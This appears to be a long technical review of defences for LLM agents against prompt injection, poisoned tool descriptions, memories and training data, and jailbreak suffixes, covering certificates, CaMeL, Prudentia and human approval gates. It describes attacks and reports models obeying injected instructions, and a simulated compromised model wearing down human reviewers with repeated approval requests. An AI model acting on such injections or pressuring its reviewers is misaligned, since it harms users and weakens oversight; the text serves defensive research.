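Baheri and Wei first tested their filter on a grid of 49 cells with a dangerous block in the centre, where the true probabilities are known. With a ceiling of 10% and logs of 12,000 episodes, the filter had a certified risk of at most 7.2% and an exact worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then built new filters from 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified value every time. However, the filter from the first test was so cautious that it forbade 50.5% of the available state-action combinations, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the logged observations.

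The second test was a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a production file. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent agent and contained none of the dangerous sequences. One method treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. A rule against any action seen fewer than 10 times was safe, but it forbade 80.2% of the 96 combinations. The robust filter was also safe and forbade 4.2%, or about four.

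This success against unseen hazards depends on the engineers' lists of possible outcomes. If they had omitted a harmful outcome from a list, the guarantee would not have held.

The same filter then screened calls from a scripted agent and from three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, with each size run at two levels of randomness. Each of these seven agents ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a prompt injection. When the filter blocked a call, the agent could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. The table shows results for the scripted agent and for the models with randomness switched off.

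| Agent | Unsafe episodes, without and with the filter | Successful episodes, without and with the filter | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% and 0% | 99.3% and 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% and 0% | 3.3% and 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% and 0% | 55.3% and 55.3% | 6.5 |

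None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence. For the largest model, the filter blocked only the 39 deletions specified in the injections. Feedback from the filter can also help. The middle model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, but when the filter refused the change, it asked. The smallest model never completed the task, with or without the filter. The worst-case calculation bounds harm but does not predict how useful an agent will be, so usefulness still has to be tested with the filter running.

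The weakest point is the assumption that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one, and found no evidence that it did in either environment. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test detected a dependence in 4 of 7 combinations. The test can therefore detect a missing fact but, as they point out, cannot show that the facts are sufficient.

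Small violations of the assumption can matter. If the probabilities of the next state can differ by a total of η depending on earlier history, the risk bound may rise by up to Tη/2 over T calls. For ten calls and an η of 0.01, the increase could be as large as 5 percentage points, which would equal a 5% ceiling. In the file-system data, chance alone can produce apparent differences of up to about 0.20, so the test would not detect a real difference of 0.01.

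Both environments were also small, and Baheri and Wei built them themselves. A payments agent with a daily cap would need facts about how much it can still spend, such as "less than 100 remains". Each additional fact can double the number of states, and the logs have to cover every state the agent needs for its work.

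## Certificates against tampered prompts, tool descriptions, memory and training data

Baheri and Wei's filter limits harm no matter why the agent proposed an action. Other researchers certify the agent's own behaviour when an attacker has tampered with its tool descriptions, stored memories, training data or prompts. Like the certificates for typed tool returns, each of these has a budget, but the budgets count very different things.

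### Tool descriptions

An agent with access to hundreds of tools cannot read every description. A search step, called the retriever, shortlists tools whose descriptions resemble the request, and the language model chooses one of them. Neither can inspect a tool's code, so anyone who can publish a tool can influence the choice through its name and description.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, measured this weakness with a method called ToolCert. The conference version, *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, calls it CATS. The attacker may add a limited number of tools to the pool but cannot alter the existing tools, the retriever or the agent. After each round, the attacker learns which tool the agent chose and may rewrite the added tools. The attacker's budget limits both the number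 of added tools and the number of rounds. In the tests, the pool held 300 tools, the shortlist held ten, and a language model acted as the attacker for up to ten rounds.

Each trial uses one randomly drawn request and succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. ToolCert treats the trials like tosses of a biased coin and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate from a 95% confidence interval. An agent that succeeded in all of 100 trials would get a bound of about 0.96. (The published pseudocode puts the number of failures where this formula needs the number of successes, but the reported bounds near zero suggest that the actual code does not make this mistake.)

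| Attack | What the added tools do | No attack | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial selection | Look better than the right tool, with words like "official" or "v2" | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Top-N saturation | Fill the shortlist with near-copies | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Intent shifting | Imitate a system instruction that points to another tool | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
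| Abstention trigger | Contain text that makes the model refuse | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Privilege escalation | Copy the right tool but demand administrator rights | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The first column of numbers is the accuracy without added tools, and the others are lower bounds. These bounds would fall with more rounds even if the attacker learned nothing, because the agent has to be right in every round. The table therefore does not show how much of the fall is due to the rewriting.

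The order of the milder attacks is also uncertain. Across all 16 pairings of an attacking and a defending model, privilege escalation lowered accuracy by an average of 0.33 and intent shifting by only 0.05. In the table, however, intent shifting does more damage than privilege escalation after ten rounds.

A better retriever would solve only part of the problem. Saturation pushed the correct tool off the shortlist in 91% of cases. When Yeon and colleagues guaranteed the correct tool a place on the shortlist, accuracy under attack rose from 0.28 to 0.44, so the model still chose wrongly more than half the time.

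The bound is the lower end of a confidence interval for average performance, although the paper describes it as a guarantee on worst-case performance. It covers new requests from the same source and new tools from the same attacker, a language model following a template, but not every tool description that someone could write. The low bounds are still informative, because one successful attacker is enough to reveal a weakness. A high bound would be much less informative, since a different attacker might do better.

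The main tests used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports newer measurements, without certificates, from tests of 18 models in July 2026. The attack success rate was 4.6% when the agents ran in the framework AG2, 16.6% in Pydantic AI, and 23–24% in Haystack, Google ADK, Semantic Kernel and LlamaIndex. The frameworks ran largely the same models, so the choice of framework seems to matter a great deal. These rates and ToolCert's bounds come from different attacks, so comparing them does not measure progress.

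ToolCert certifies something closer to an action than to a text, because choosing a tool is part of acting. But success is judged only by which tool the agent picks, so an agent that picked the right payment tool and entered the wrong account number would pass. The bound also describes an agent's average performance over many requests, so a gate cannot use it to approve a particular call.

### Stored memories

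Many agents save notes from earlier sessions in a database and retrieve the relevant ones when a new question arrives. An attacker who inserts a false note can mislead other users later. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a defence with two parts, one for attackers who write to the database directly and one for those who go through the agent.

The first part signs every entry the agent saves, using a secret key on the server. The retriever ignores unsigned entries. In tests with 15 questions about company policy, direct writes to the database misled the undefended agent in 93–100% of cases and the protected agent in none. Signatures cannot stop a legitimate user who persuades the agent to save a false note, because the agent then signs it.

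The second part is for this case, and its budget is the number of poisoned entries among those retrieved. The system retrieves *m* candidates, draws *k* of them at random, and has the model answer from that sample. It repeats this several times and takes a vote over the answers.

Suppose one of 20 candidates is poisoned and each run reads five. The poisoned entry is in a given run with probability 5/20, or 25%. With five runs, a malicious majority needs at least three runs that contain it. The probability of three, four or five such runs is

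10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The bound holds whatever the false note contains, because it assumes that every run that reads the note gives the malicious answer. It weakens to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. Getting back to 10% takes 39 candidates for two poisoned entries and 57 for three. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and filtering out near-duplicates to keep the number of poisoned entries low. An attacker with many accounts could get around the per-user limit.

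The measured rates were close to the bound. With 20 legitimate entries and one poisoned entry in the store, the agent gave the malicious answer in 8.0% of 450 trials. With ten legitimate entries, the rate was 37.8%, against a bound of 41.5%. In a more realistic test, where the attacker could only talk to the agent and the agent saved the false note itself, the defence reduced malicious answers from 65.3% to 5.3% of 150 trials. An uncertified alternative, which compares the agent's answer with one given without any memories, let through 3.8% in the 20-entry setting. That is lower than the certified defence's 8.0%, but the alternative has no known limit.

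The theorem bounds the chance of a malicious majority, but the published algorithm can return a malicious answer without one. It has a language model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, then returns an answer with the most common label. With five runs, two malicious answers can tie for first place if the other three split two to one. If such ties can go to the attacker, the worst case is the chance that at least two runs contain the poisoned entry, which is 36.7%. With seven runs, three malicious answers can win outright if the other four split evenly between the other two labels. The system could avoid this by answering only when one label has a strict majority.

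The labels are also a problem because a judge that could reliably recognise malicious answers could discard them without a vote. A deployed system would more plausibly have a judge that groups answers making the same claim. Some grouping is necessary because counting identical wordings favours the attacker. Honest runs may say "I don't know" in three different ways, while two poisoned runs repeat the same false figure and win the vote. In one set of 15 trials, the attack succeeded in 93.3% when the system counted wordings and in 13.3% when it counted labels.

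Random sampling suppresses rare correct information as well as rare false information. If only one of 20 entries contains the right answer, there is just a 10.4% chance that a majority of runs will include it. In tests, correct answers to ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but the store held just ten legitimate entries. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one.

The certificate covers a text answer, not an action. A false answer causes damage indirectly, if the agent acts on it. The runs could instead vote on a proposed tool call, and the same arithmetic would limit the chance that a poisoned call wins a majority. Sharma's experiments do not test this.

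### Training data

An attacker may also plant examples in the data used to train a model to use tools. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies tool choices against this attack. The attacker's budget is the number of training examples added or removed, so replacing an example counts as two changes. The attacker may know the data, the model's architecture and the training settings.

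The method builds on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed function of each example decides which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and can affect only one model.

Suppose six of ten models vote for send_invoice, three for check_balance and one for delete_account. An attacker who controls one model can narrow the vote to five against four, but send_invoice still wins. An attacker who controls two can make check_balance win by five votes to four. Making delete_account win takes three, which gives it four votes and leaves the other two actions with three each. The older certificate protects against any change of outcome, so it covers one changed example. Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation calculates the protection against a particular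 harmful outcome. If that outcome is delete_account, it covers two changed examples.

A tool call consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one after another, and changing an early token affects all later ones. The models can therefore vote on each token before moving on to the next. The whole call then tolerates only as many changed examples as its least secure token, so if the certificate tolerates 200 for the tool's name but 12 for the amount, it tolerates 12 for the call. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster but may split the vote between slightly different wordings.

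For the main experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. They counted any other valid call as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set.

With 500 models, the highest possible value is about 250, so in at least half of the test cases nearly all the models agreed. The last stage of training used only 100 examples per model, so much of this agreement probably came from the model they all started from. The certificate covers only the examples added in this last stage, so the original model is part of the trusted computing base.

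A certified choice can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that poisoning within the budget did not determine the choice. The vote picked the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the original model without extra training. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response. Training only the last three layers of each model made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median budget to 163 examples.

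The proof assumes that one changed example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues argue that certificates are overly conservative when they treat the voting models as black boxes. Their method addresses attackers who change training labels.

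Voting may also help against attacks that exceed the certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker tested an attack that altered about 10% of the data used to align a model, so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make it mention a chosen name. In the worst case, the attack made the name appear in an extra 48.9% of responses from a single model, but only 5.7% when 20 models voted. The certificates for those 20 models covered at most nine changed examples, so they do not guarantee this protection.

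Each certificate also covers only one prompt. If an attacker adds a trigger phrase to the prompt, the models may vote differently, and the original certificate no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker list attacks through prompts and hidden triggers as open problems.

### Prompts

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, protects chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce text it should refuse. The attacker adds a suffix, a string of characters, to the end of a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's responses. If most are safe, it returns one of the safe ones. The idea is that a few random changes stop a finely tuned suffix from working.

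The original certificate assumed that a suffix always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change and levels off above zero. They instead call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* or more of its characters have changed. *k* counts the random changes the defence makes and does not limit what the attacker writes.

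If *X* is the number of changed characters that fall in the suffix, each copy is safe with probability

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr(X ≥ k).

In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the 240. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the chance that at least six changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.929. If SmoothLLM makes three copies, the probability that at least two are safe is 98.6%. With the ten copies that Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest, the probability that at least half are safe exceeds 99.99%.

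That figure holds only if ε applies to every suffix, but they estimate ε from average success rates. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any random change and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, yet voting would never stop the resistant suffixes, no matter how many copies the system made. The defence would then work against 95% of suffixes, not 99.99%, and an attacker who found a resistant one could keep using it.

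The attacker is also non-adaptive, so it cannot see the random changes or adjust the suffix to them. The study estimated ε from two existing attacks, GCG and PAIR, on the 7-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Vicuna. GCG searches for strings that often look like nonsense and easily stop working when they contain typing errors. PAIR rewrites the request in persuasive ordinary language, which survives such errors much better.

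An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM could look for a suffix that works in most randomly altered copies of the prompt. Such a suffix would raise ε, and a certificate based on the old value would no longer apply. Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that such attacks are possible in theory but expect random character changes to make the search difficult. They recommend re-estimating ε for each combination of model and attack, which a defender can do only for known attacks.

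The certificate bounds the chance that a chatbot's text counts as a jailbreak, not the chance of a harmful action. SmoothLLM would also be awkward in an agent that needs exact details, because changing 10% of the characters in a prompt leaves a 16-digit account number intact in fewer than one copy in five.

### Why long text is harder to smooth

Smoothing works best with numerical inputs, because with Gaussian noise the likelihood-ratio cut-off that defines the worst model can fall anywhere, which leads to a simple formula. In their paper on hybrid smoothing, Delattre and colleagues explain that this fails for text on its own, because many noisy texts share the same ratio and the cut-off may have to split them.

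Suppose, for example, that noise swaps a single two-valued label 25% of the time, and the model passes 90% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, the model passes every copy with the original label (75% of all copies) and 60% of the swapped ones (another 15%). If an attacker had swapped the label before the noise was applied, the same model would pass 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 70%, of the noisy copies. For a long text, the calculation has to cover every possible noisy text, unless the noise is regular enough to sort them into a few groups.

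Noise also destroys more of a text's meaning. Suppose an attacker has changed three words, and the defence hides each word with the same probability. To hide all three in half of the copies, the defence must hide each word about 79% of the time, which leaves about 21 words of a 100-word message visible. With three typed labels, a gate needs no noise because it can list every combination.

A certificate for typed records can use a policy to determine whether the action is permitted at each nearby record. Certificates for text also usually lack such a policy, so they can normally only require the output to stay the same across nearby texts. This requirement can be wrong, because "pay Ann" and "pay Anna" differ by one letter but should lead to different payments.

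### Budgets in different units

| Input | What the budget counts | What the certificate covers | Example | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tool return | Wrong labels and numerical distance | Every record within the budget | One label and a drift of 0.10 | A permitted action |
| Tool descriptions | Added tools and rounds of rewriting | An average over requests and one attacker's tools, with stated confidence | Accuracy of at least 0.09 after ten rounds of saturation | The choice of tool |
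| Memory | Poisoned entries among those retrieved | Any false notes within the budget, with a probability over the random samples | At most a 10.4% chance of a malicious majority with one poisoned entry in 20 | A text answer |
| Training data | Added or removed examples | Every change within the budget, for one prompt | Fewer than 249 changes among 50,000 examples, for the median case | The choice of tool |
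| Prompt | Random changes made by the defence, with no limit on the attacker's text | Suffixes that fail as often as the estimate assumes | k = 6 and ε = 0.05 | Whether a text is a jailbreak |

A company that used all five methods could not claim protection against one wrong label, one false memory and 248 poisoned examples at once, because each certificate assumes that the other inputs are intact. Combined attacks can succeed where separate ones fail. Suppose five models vote on a tool, four for the safe one and one for a harmful one. A poisoned training example or a false memory alone could switch one vote to the harmful tool, and the safe tool would still win by three to two. If both attacks occur and switch different votes, the harmful tool wins.

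Adding the failure probabilities is also invalid unless each one still holds during the other attacks. Sharma's bound of 10.4% assumes that every run without a poisoned memory is harmless. If poisoned training data makes some of those runs harmful too, the true probability of harm can be higher. A valid combined guarantee would need to cover simultaneous changes to all the inputs in a single neighbourhood, as hybrid smoothing does for text and images.

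The gate on the payments agent is less exposed, but a malicious tool description could lead the agent to call an attacker's risk-scoring tool instead of the real one. If validation accepts the result, the score can be wrong by far more than 0.10.

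## Guarantees against prompt injection by separating data from control

A smoothed text classifier can tolerate a few altered words, so it fits a threat model in which the attacker tampers with part of someone else's text. But an agent that browses the web often reads pages that the attacker wrote entirely. Such a page has no harmless original that differs from it by only a few words, so a small edit budget does not describe the attack. A budget large enough to include the attack would also include every other page that anyone could write.

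A useful agent's output has to depend on the pages it reads, as a summary does. A guarantee for arbitrary text can therefore only protect something narrower, such as whether a payment is approved or which tools run. If the designer builds the system so that untrusted text cannot affect that part, the guarantee holds for text of any wording and length, and nobody has to predict what an attacker will write.

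### A gate that never reads the text

The gate that Delattre and colleagues propose receives the typed record *z* and the proposed action *a*, but not the free text *m* that comes with the record. For any two texts m and m′,

Allow(z, m, a) = Allow(z, m′, a),

because the gate's code never uses the text. The argument applies to every gate with this design, certified or not, as long as the software keeps untrusted text out of the typed fields.

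Delattre and colleagues tested this by injecting instructions into the text. Without a gate, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0.187 with harmless text to 0.333 with injected text. A more defensive prompt hardly helped, with rates of 0.173 and 0.333. With a typed gate, the rate was 0 for both kinds of text, whether the gate was certified or only trained.

The separation explains why the rate did not rise, but its initial value of zero depended on the gate judging the records correctly.

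The injected text still affected the agent, raising the share of cases in which it proposed a privileged action from 85% to 100%. The gate stopped the unsafe proposals, but the guarantee does not cover choosing the wrong tool or making a permitted payment that nobody asked for.

A gate that is immune to injected text can still make wrong decisions when the record contains errors. In another of their tests, which used features from real card transactions, a simple rule and a trained gate stopped every attack from a fixed set of eight texts and an adaptive set of 13, but both approved every joint-gap witness.

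### CaMeL: planning before reading

A gate on typed fields works for payments, but an email assistant has to work with free text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which lets the agent use untrusted text without showing it to the model that decides what to do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes CaMeL as an instance of the dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads the untrusted text.

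Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Ann the total from a supplier's latest invoice. The supplier's email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. A system of this kind handles the task in five steps:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the total, send the total to Ann.
2. The system fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The planner can refer to the variable but cannot see what it contains.
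3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the total. It works in isolation and cannot call tools itself.
4. The system labels the total with its source and with the people who may receive it. The policy uses these labels, or capabilities, to decide where the value may go.
5. Before the email goes out, the system checks the labels against the policy for sending emails. Ann's address comes from the user's own contacts and she may see the total, so the call runs.

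The hidden line has no effect on the plan, because the planner wrote the program without seeing it. The line may still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong total.

The check in the fifth step matters more if the user asks the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gives. The plan is still fixed, but the attacker chooses one of its arguments. Under a policy that requires a trusted recipient, the system would stop the call or ask the user.

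Whatever the email contains, it cannot add a step to the plan, and no tool receives data that the policy bars it from receiving. This guarantee assumes that the labels and the policy are correct and that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. It does not cover the accuracy of the data, so if the injection makes the reader return 9,800 instead of 980, Ann receives the false figure.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL also cannot carry out some legitimate requests, such as "do everything on the list in this email", because its plans cannot depend on what the tools return. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Ray also used, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, while an undefended system solved 84%. These figures come from a summary of the CaMeL paper in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026).

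### Prudentia: tracking what the planner has read

Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, lets the planner open untrusted text but restricts what it may do afterwards. It uses information-flow control, an older security technique in which every piece of data carries labels that pass to anything derived from it. Prudentia builds on FIDES, an earlier agent that also uses this technique.

In the AgentDojo tests, each value has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. When the agent combines values, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. The planner's context has labels too, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted.

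Before each call, the system compares these labels with the limits in the policy. Write ℓ for the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, and ℓᵢ for the label of argument *i*. The policy sets a limit π for the call and πᵢ for each argument, and the call passes if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every *i*,

where ⊑ means "at most as restricted as". Kolluri and colleagues use two policies, which they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

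- *Trusted action* permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the planner chose it in a trusted context.
- *Permitted flow* permits a call that sends data only if every recipient may read the data.

A tool call that fails its check goes to a person for approval. For example, if the planner opens the supplier's email and then proposes a payment, the payment needs approval even if the email was harmless, because opening it made the context untrusted.

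FIDES enforces the same policies but does not show them to its planner, which may open text unnecessarily. Prudentia tells the planner which policy applies to each tool and requires it to justify opening a variable. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, endorsing it removes the check on every later call that the instruction causes.

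If the labels and policies are correct, Prudentia guarantees two things for any text. A call under the trusted-action policy cannot run in a context that contains unendorsed untrusted text unless a person approves the call. A call under the permitted-flow policy can send data only to people who are allowed to read it, unless a person approves an exception. An injection could still make the agent send Ann a misleading message if she is allowed to read everything in it.

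### Counting human approvals

Most evaluations of such defences report the share of tasks the agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the defences look worse than they are, because secured agents have to finish without any human approval while the undefended agent may act freely. In practice, users of coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot have to approve consequential calls.

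They therefore propose two measures. The approval load is the total number of calls that fail the policy check across all successfully completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most *k* such calls per task, so TCR@0 is the share completed without any approval. The table shows their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approval |
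|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, with approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With the o4-mini model, Prudentia had a larger advantage over FIDES in approvals. Its load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%) when approvals were unlimited. Failed tasks do not count towards the load, so failing more often can lower it, but a difference of 2.5 percentage points is too small to explain a load about half the size.

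Kolluri and colleagues infer that no attacks succeed on AgentDojo from the design and from an assumption that people reject every harmful call that reaches them, which Anthropic's testers rarely did. They did not measure this result. A company could avoid depending on its reviewers by automatically blocking every failing call. Its completion rate would then be TCR@0, which is 59.1% with o3-mini.

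The evaluation of Prudentia did include attacks on a second benchmark, WASP, in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the basic agent from its task. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to open untrusted text. The result confirms that the separation works in the easier case, where the task does not depend on untrusted text.

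### Allow-lists, argument checks and approval compared

CaMeL and Prudentia need a special agent design. Aljumaily and colleagues tested simpler checks that sit outside the model, using 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out any action that the user's request did not authorise. They compared four checks:

- An *allow-list* permits only certain tools.
- *Simple argument checks* also inspect details such as the recipient of an email.
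- *Hardened argument checks* resist tricks such as a lookalike address or a file path that leads out of the permitted folder.
- *Task-bound capabilities* permit only the calls that the user's request authorises. A further rule restricts where confidential data may go.

They also modelled human approval and taint tracking. Taint tracking marks a session once the agent has read untrusted content, so that the system can then require approval for more actions.

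The table's first column of figures comes from running the checks on 33 attack variants without a language model. The next two come from real runs with two small Qwen2.5 models, each with 156 attack episodes per defence. The last column comes from a simulation in which an attacker controls the model completely and tries every available variant.

| Defence | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks carried out, 7-billion-parameter model | Attacks carried out, compromised model (simulated) |
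|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66% | 86% | 100% |
| Allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% | 92% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 92% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 62% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1 | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| Capabilities and approval of severe actions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 23% |
| Capabilities, approval and taint tracking | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 9% |
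| Approval and taint tracking only | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

The simple and hardened checks performed about equally with the real models, because the attacks did not vary in how the arguments were written. The test of 33 variants shows a difference between the checks that a more determined attacker would find. A company could easily miss this difference if it tested its gate only with standard injections.

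Task-bound capabilities did best, partly because Aljumaily and colleagues gave this check the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge success. A company would have to derive such a list from each user's request. In the simulation, missing rules quickly weakened the check. On a scale from 0 to 10, a compromised model caused harm of 0.69 with all the rules in place, 1.62 with 80% of them and 5.32 with 40%.

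All the attacks that got past the capabilities in the real runs came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the injection told it to write a false one. The larger model carried out 12 of these attacks and the smaller model 2. The 156 episodes covered 13 tasks, or 12 episodes per task, so the larger model apparently complied every time. No check on tools or arguments can stop this attack, because the call is permitted and only its content is false.

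*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a paper from an ICLR 2026 workshop, also found that policy checks let some injections through. It tested agents that respond to computer outages, where an attacker can plant instructions in tickets, logs or tool outputs. Without a gate, 64% of injections succeeded. With only policy checks and checks on the format of each call, 4% still did, all through tool outputs. A fuller gate, which could also rewrite a command as a trial run or pass it to a person, blocked every injection, but the agent took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4 to contain an outage. These runs used a simulator with a scripted planner in place of a language model, so the 4% is not an estimate of how often real agents would fail.

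### How much human approval adds

In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, asking people to approve only severe actions gave no extra protection over task-bound capabilities, which had already blocked every unauthorised severe action. Approval helped when taint tracking also sent people less severe actions, such as writing a report after reading untrusted content. Successful attacks by a compromised model then fell from 23% to 9%, but people had to handle 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

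However, the simulated reviewer was unusually attentive, catching 90% of harmful calls when fresh and fewer as workload and repeated requests increased. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, attacks would succeed in at least 20% of episodes, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

With human approval but no check on the actions, a compromised model caused severe harm in 100% of episodes because it kept requesting approval until the reviewer made a mistake. Allowing one approval request per episode and automatically refusing any others reduced this to 17.3%. The same limit would protect reviewers who work behind a stronger gate.

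Taint tracking can also fail, for instance if the software loses the mark when the model rewrites a text. In the simulation with task-bound capabilities, a complete failure of taint tracking brought the harm score back to 0.69, the same as with capabilities alone. A designer who relaxed the capabilities because taint tracking seemed reliable would lose that protection.

### Whether probabilistic defences are enough

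Many developers rely on defences that make attacks less likely to work but do not rule them out. They add warnings to the prompt, mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it (spotlighting), or use a second model to detect injections.

Probabilistic defences can work very well in tests. In Aljumaily and colleagues' runs with the larger model, spotlighting combined with a detector stopped all 156 attacks without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. Task-bound capabilities let 12 attacks through in the same test. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded in the outside evaluation of Anthropic's gate. Probabilistic defences also don't need a complete policy, and because they can judge content, they have some chance of catching a false report. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation has reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% and does not prevent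 mistakes a model makes without an attacker.

The main objection is that these tests mostly use attacks that do not adapt to the defence. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who designed attacks specifically for 12 recent defences. These attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that relying entirely on probabilistic defences "is not an option" for security-critical applications.

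Results also vary by model. The combination that stopped every attack on the larger Qwen model let 10% through on the smaller one and reduced its completion of harmless tasks from 50% to 37%. A warning in the prompt cut the larger model's compliance with injections from 86% to 55% but had no clear effect on the smaller one. Even on the larger model, Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that an attacker with ten attempts would get past the warning 85% of the time.

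More capable models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran an agent on a real server with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, faced 169 attacks, of which between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Instructions posted in a group chat worked every time. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates may be out of date.

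Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and an authorisation check on tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the two layers together stopped every attack and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless work. But they had tailored the defence to these attacks, and they warn against treating the result as a general safety claim. The result also does not show that a filter alone is enough, because the authorisation check enforced fixed rules.

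The case against relying on a probabilistic defence alone is stronger for actions such as payments. An attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost, and even if the miss rate is small, the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with each attempt. Where a company can write down which actions a request authorises, a deterministic check should provide the guarantee. A probabilistic defence is still useful behind it, for example to catch false content in permitted actions and to reduce the number of attacks that reach a reviewer.

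### What CaMeL and the neighbourhood certificate each miss

CaMeL checks where a value came from and where it may go, while the neighbourhood certificate checks whether an action would still be safe if the record were slightly wrong. Delattre and colleagues compared the two on one case for each kind of check.

| Case | CaMeL | Neighbourhood certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from an approved source, but the record is a joint-gap witness | Allows | Blocks |
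| An attacker injected the value, but the action is safe everywhere within the budget | Blocks | Allows |

The payment with a credit-check score of 0.46 is an example of the first case. CaMeL would not block it, because the score comes from a tool that the agent is supposed to use.

In the second case, an attacker plants a risk score of 0.20 in a web page and the agent uses it. CaMeL blocks the payment because the score comes from an untrusted source. If the record still passed validation, the certificate would allow the payment, however high the true score was.

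The certificate's own developers made the comparison, which shows that each kind of case exists but not how common it is. Still, the logic is easy to check, and a company could require an action to pass both tests.

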